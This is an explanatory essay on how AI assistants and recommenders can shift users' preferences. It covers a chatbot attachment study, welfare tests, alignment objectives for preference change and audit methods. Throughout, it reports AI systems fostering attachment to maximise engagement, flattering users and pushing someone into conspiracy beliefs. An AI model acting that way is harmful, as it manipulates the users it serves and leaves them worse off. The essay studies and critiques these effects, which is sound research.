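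Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have more). The two usually rise and fall together, but they can diverge, as they do in the models of harmful habits.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the 20th the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. An adaptive reference point would produce both trends, since people would get used to warmth that had first felt like a gain and to coldness that had first felt like a loss. Helpfulness ratings did not converge in this way, but they had hardly differed to begin with.

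Wanting, which Kirk and colleagues measured mainly by how sad people felt when conversations ended, did not fade. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and increased over the month with every version, though mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Those who had used a relationship-seeking version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the version they used made no detectable difference to this inclination a month later.

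At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. This measure is useful because it does not rely on self-reported feelings, but it gives weaker support because, on average, the relationship-seeking versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

Over the month, 23.0% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This figure includes people who talked to the cold versions, so most of it was not due to the relationship-seeking behaviour. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who also discussed personal and emotional matters instead of politics.

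The relationship-seeking versions brought no detectable improvement in emotional health or in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others. Such an improvement might have made it sensible to want the AI more, even if people didn't notice the benefit. These versions made people feel slightly better straight after a conversation, but that effect also shrank over the month. In the habit models, this would count as a mildly harmful habit, although the study did not test whether participants foresaw it.

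A moderately relationship-seeking version was the most engaging and created the most attachment, while the warmest version put people off. An optimiser that adjusted warmth to maximise engagement would therefore arrive at about the level that creates the most attachment, even if its objective did not include attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unadjusted model to that level.

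They also point out that companies usually train assistants on people's preferences in single conversations. In this study, a company that relied on first-conversation ratings would have estimated the appeal of relationship-seeking behaviour at nearly three times what it was a month later.

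## Deciding whether the person was made worse off

Economists usually treat a voluntary purchase as evidence that the buyer gains from it. That inference is weaker when the seller has changed what the good is worth to the buyer. In the earlier two-period illustration, a naive buyer pays 10 for a habit-forming good and then 14 for a second unit. She pays the 14 voluntarily, because she would now feel worse without the good. Her choice shows that buying again is no worse for her than stopping, but not that she gained by starting.

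Ratings have the same weakness, because a system can raise them by lowering people's expectations. O'Donoghue and Sprenger use "preferences" in their survey to mean models of what people do, not of what they would like to do. Such a model can therefore predict every purchase correctly without showing whether the buyer was harmed.

### Six tests applied to one sale

To decide whether the sale harmed the buyer, we need a way to score what happened and something to compare it with. The good is worth 10 to her in each period, and once she has used it, going without it feels like −4. The table scores three possible histories in four ways.

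| Scored by | Buys at 10, then at 14 | Buys at 10, then stops | Never buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption utility alone | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total utility as she feels it | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Her initial preferences | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Her later preferences | −4 | −4 | −8 |

Consumption utility leaves out gains and losses, so a seller cannot improve the score just by lowering the buyer's expectations. But it also leaves out real distress, because it treats stopping after the first unit as harmless even though she would miss the good. If the −4 is a physical withdrawal symptom and not a comparison with what she is used to, it should count in consumption utility too, but we can't tell which it is from her purchases.

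Total utility counts everything the person feels at the time she feels it. Its weakness is that an optimiser can score well by making her easier to please.

Judging by her initial preferences has the advantage that the seller has not yet influenced them. By that standard, she pays 24 for goods worth 20, and the second purchase is the mistake. But it would also count any taste she acquired later as a harm to her, however much pleasure it gave her.

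Her later preferences reflect experience she lacked at the start. Once she has the habit, she finds the second purchase acceptable, because buying and stopping both give her −4. She would also judge the whole sale to be 4 better than never buying. That comparison is misleading because she is judging life without the good by her current tastes, and she would not have missed the good if she had never tried it.

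Another test is whether she would have made the same choice with full foresight. She would have paid at most 6 for the first unit, so she would have refused this deal. The test separates harm caused by her mistake from the ordinary cost of buying something. However, people can be made worse off even with foresight. The buyer facing random sales foresaw everything and would still have been better off never buying. The test also doesn't settle which preferences a far-sighted person should act on. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy and he would dislike the life once he had it.

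The last test compares her with someone who never met the seller. Her total utility is 4 lower, a harm we would miss if we asked only whether she should stop now. But the test is easy for a seller to pass. Prices of 6 and 14 would leave her at 0, the same as with no contact, although a rival selling at cost would have left her with 20.

### Whether gains and losses should count

Economists have long disagreed about whether to measure welfare by consumption utility or total utility when preferences are reference-dependent. Some see gain–loss utility as a bias that makes people choose badly and should not count towards their welfare. Others see disappointment as part of how well someone's life goes. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, make this judgement a parameter of their model and ask when it changes the conclusion about welfare.

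Moving a person's reference point has two effects. The direct effect is that she compares the same outcome with a different standard, and the behavioural effect is that she chooses differently. If gain–loss utility counts towards her welfare, only the direct effect matters for a small change, because she was already choosing what was best for her. If gain–loss utility is a bias, only the behavioural effect matters.

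Suppose x units of a good are worth 10x − ½x² to someone, each unit costs 5, and she feels an extra loss of 2 for each unit she falls short of her reference point. Without a reference point, she would buy 5 units.

| | Units bought | Welfare if gain–loss utility is a bias | Welfare if it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point of 8 | 7 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Reference point of 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Reference point of 8, with a tax of 1 per unit that she gets back as a lump sum | 6 | 12 | 8 |

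Lowering the reference point helps her on either view. Reck and Seibold prove that this holds generally when loss aversion applies to a single good and sensitivity to losses does not diminish. The tax cuts her overspending but leaves her further below her standard, so it helps only if gain–loss utility is a bias. If gain–loss utility gets partial weight, the tax in this example helps when that weight is below 0.75.

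Reck and Seibold apply their model to retirement in Germany, where many people retire at exactly the pension system's normal retirement age. Raising that age lowers people's reference point for leisure, and in the simple model this increases welfare whether or not gain–loss utility counts as part of welfare. The welfare effect of paying people more to retire later does depend on whether gain–loss utility counts.

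Taken literally, the model implies that the normal retirement age should be as high as possible. Reck and Seibold consider this too extreme, and show that the effect can reverse if people also have a reference point for consumption. In the published version (2026), they claim a benefit only from local increases. The same caution applies to claims that an optimiser helps people by lowering their standards. Lowering what a shopper expects to own may make disappointment less frequent, but lowering the price they expect to pay makes any given price more painful.

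### Eight objectives and their failures

Most methods for training AI systems to do what people want treat those wants as fixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) includes preference change among the challenges for this approach. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues examine what a system should maximise when it can change the person whose wants it serves. Their model has five parts:

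- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the system's actions
- T, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person
- R_θ, the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to each step

Because each θ has its own scoring function, the model can represent how a person in one cognitive state would score a step taken in another. A sober person can say what she would want done if she were drunk. If no policy is best by the scores of every θ she could reach, the designer has to decide which θ's scores count. Carroll and colleagues call such problems normatively ambiguous and compare eight ways of deciding.

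| Objective | What it maximises | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Scores by her preferences at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Scores by her preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | Scores by her preferences at the start | Can lock her into old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Scores by the preferences she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
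| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time scores, without altering how her preferences evolve | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current step's score | Still permits clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Scores by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose them |
| ParetoUD | Outcomes at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences she could reach | Often permits only inaction |

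A system that maximises a person's initial preferences may still change them. The would-be poet initially prefers a life of poetry, so the system pushes him into it. He then dislikes every step, but the system keeps encouraging him.

Carroll and colleagues argue that, of these objectives, recommenders trained to maximise long-run engagement are closest to real-time reward, and chatbots trained on people's judgements of finished answers are closest to final reward. This may help explain why chatbots flatter people. They also prove, for a simple model with two cognitive states, that real-time reward always favours changing the person if her average score would be higher afterwards and the horizon is long enough.

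ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is their own proposal. A policy π qualifies if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the preferences in θ. Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that it cannot improve by some θ without making it worse by another. The sale at 10 and then 14 fails, because by her initial preferences it is 4 worse than never buying. Prices that add up to 20 or less would pass.

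A harmful change can still pass the test. In the earlier free trial, a customer gets a service worth 10 for one month and then loses it. If we score both months with a reference point of 0, the trial is worth 20 and no trial is worth 0. If we score both with a reference point of 10, the trial is worth −20 and no trial is worth −60. The trial scores higher in both cases, but it leaves her 10 worse off because her reference point rises from 0 to 10 between the months. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that their model can represent a person's views about being changed only indirectly. They suggest letting people score the changes themselves.

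Carroll and colleagues argue that the seemingly simpler option of a single score that takes the person's current preferences as an input either amounts to real-time reward or leaves open which preferences to use when scoring each step.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their deliberately tiny examples show that each failure can occur, not how often it would. But the examples assume that the designer knows everyone's possible preferences and how they change, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

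### What makes a shift welcome

Some changes in what people want are good for them. People learn to enjoy difficult music, get better at a skill and come to like practising it, or start exercising and miss it when they stop. A standard that ruled out every influence on preferences would also rule out most teaching.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but after exercising she is glad of them and wants more. The states, actions and scores are the same as in the example where a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, but no rule that uses only the states, actions and scores can treat the two cases differently.

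A model of habits also describes how the person would feel without the product. The naive buyer pays 10 and then 14 both with the painful habit and with the earlier variant, an acquired taste that raises the good's value to 14 but doesn't make going without it any worse.

| | Painful habit | Acquired taste |
|---|---|---|
| Sale compared with never buying, by initial preferences | −4 | −4 |
| Sale compared with never buying, by later preferences | +4 | +4 |
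| Sale compared with never buying, by total utility as she feels it | −4 | 0 |
| How she would feel in the second period without the good | −4 | 0 |

Her purchases, her initial preferences and her later preferences are no help in telling these habits apart. The difference lies in why she will pay more:

rise in what she will pay = change in how she feels with the good − change in how she feels without it

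For the painful habit this is 0 − (−4) = 4, and for the acquired taste it is 4 − 0 = 4. The shift is harmful if she pays more mainly because being without the good has become worse, and welcome if it is mainly because having the good has become better. Many shifts do both. An injured runner may be miserable without running and still be glad that she took it up, so whether the shift made her worse off depends on the total over the whole time she has the habit and any time she spends without it.

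This method requires a scale for comparing feelings at different times, and it measures only feelings. Bob may be happier as a conspiracy theorist, but the objection is to how his preferences changed. Several proposals address that directly.

The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges herself better off. Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and requires her to approve both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends his idea to a long series of actions. Bob would object beforehand, so the stricter test protects him. Diana would object too if she considered only how she feels on the couch, but Pettigrew asks for a judgement that also gives weight to what she values at other times, so she might agree to the nudge.

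The economist David George instead looks at what people want to want. A smoker may wish she didn't crave cigarettes, while someone building a handwashing habit wants to have the habit. This test works only if the optimiser has not also changed what people want to want.

An auditor could also ask whether the person adopted her new values thoughtfully. *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion?* (Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana, 2025) uses the term "value capture" for adopting outside values, such as those in manipulative marketing, without critical reflection. Its model shows how such spending can lead to early financial ruin, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular customer reflected. Looking for deception is easier, although it would catch the car dealer's lowball and miss the shop that openly announces its random sales.

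### Replies to Carroll and colleagues

*Constructive Alignment* responds directly to the 2024 paper. It argues that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. It proposes improving people's wellbeing subject to five limits:

1. The system should not create lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
2. She should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
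3. Her preferences should stay within a set distance of where a baseline policy would have taken them.
4. Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
5. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Several limits are better than one because they fail in different cases. The buyer who paid 10 and then 14 would endorse the sale under her later preferences, so the second limit would not protect her. The fourth might not either, since the seller exploited a mistaken belief she already held. The third could protect her, because the habit moved her away from the baseline.

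That third limit has problems of its own. If Δ_t is the distance between her expected preferences under the system and under the baseline at time t, the paper requires

Δ_0 + Δ_1 + … + Δ_T ≤ B and Δ_t ≤ δ_max at every t

The paper describes the second condition as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits distance from the baseline, so it would also rule out the same change made slowly. The sum keeps growing for as long as the person stays away from the baseline. A love of exercise that lasts for years would therefore use up more of the budget B than a month-long craving.

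A more suitable baseline can help. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing an educational system with a human tutor, who would also change the student. It also concedes that comparison with no intervention is inadequate when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. The proposal is a sketch that leaves others to specify the distances, limits and baseline, and the paper reports no test of the five limits on real people.

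*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies a whole population rather than one user. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, differences between people and their social connections. Those connections complicate any comparison with someone who has never used a system, because that person may have picked up new standards from friends who do.

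### Judging a deployed system

An auditor who wants to know whether a feed or an assistant leaves its users worse off could proceed as follows.

1. **Measure a baseline.** Give some randomly chosen people access later than others. At the start, record how everyone feels, what they expect, what they would pay and what they can do unaided. Carroll and colleagues list other baselines that researchers have used for social media, including chronological feeds, random items and different recommenders. A chronological feed isolates the effect of the ranking, while the waiting group shows the effect of having the service at all. The waiting group will not reveal harm that spreads to non-users, and if its members are hooked on a worse product, a harmful one may look good.

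2. **Record people's forecasts.** Ask new users how much they will use the service, enjoy it and miss it, and check their answers later. If most people underestimate how much they will come to need it, they probably did not foresee the habit. This step misses people who foresee a habit and give in to it anyway.

3. **Run a withdrawal test.** Remove the service from a random group of established users, and compare them with people who have never had it as well as with those who keep it. With the painful habit, people who stop and people who continue both end up at −4, so comparing only those two groups would suggest that the product does no harm. People who never started are at 0. The test must also last long enough. If a habit fades by 10% a week, about two thirds of it is left after four weeks, so a short test mostly measures craving. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment before the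 2018 American elections in which people who lost access to Facebook reported higher wellbeing and became less polarised, but also followed the news less. Mood alone would have missed the last two effects, just as it would miss a skill that someone had gained or lost.

4. **Inspect several horizons.** Add up how people feel from first use until the effects of withdrawal have faded, and report the total at several dates. The free trial, for example, looks good after one month and bad after two. The longest horizon should be at least as long as the one over which the company trains or selects its system, since changes to users could pay off for the company at any point within it. Even a long study will miss slower changes. Ratings may also drift, because someone whose standards have risen may give a lower score to the same experience, so the auditor should ask people to rate a few fixed examples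 each time.

5. **Score the results by more than one standard.** If total utility, initial preferences and later preferences all favour the service over no contact, the case for it is strong, provided that people's beliefs have not become less accurate. If only later preferences favour it, as with the sale at 10 and then 14, the auditor should give them little weight, because the optimiser helped to create them. If people feel better but their earlier selves would have objected, the auditor needs to find out whether they knew how they might change and agreed to it. For someone like Bob, who may be happier because he now believes things that are false, better measurement will not settle the question. The auditor has to decide whether being happier for that reason counts as being better off.
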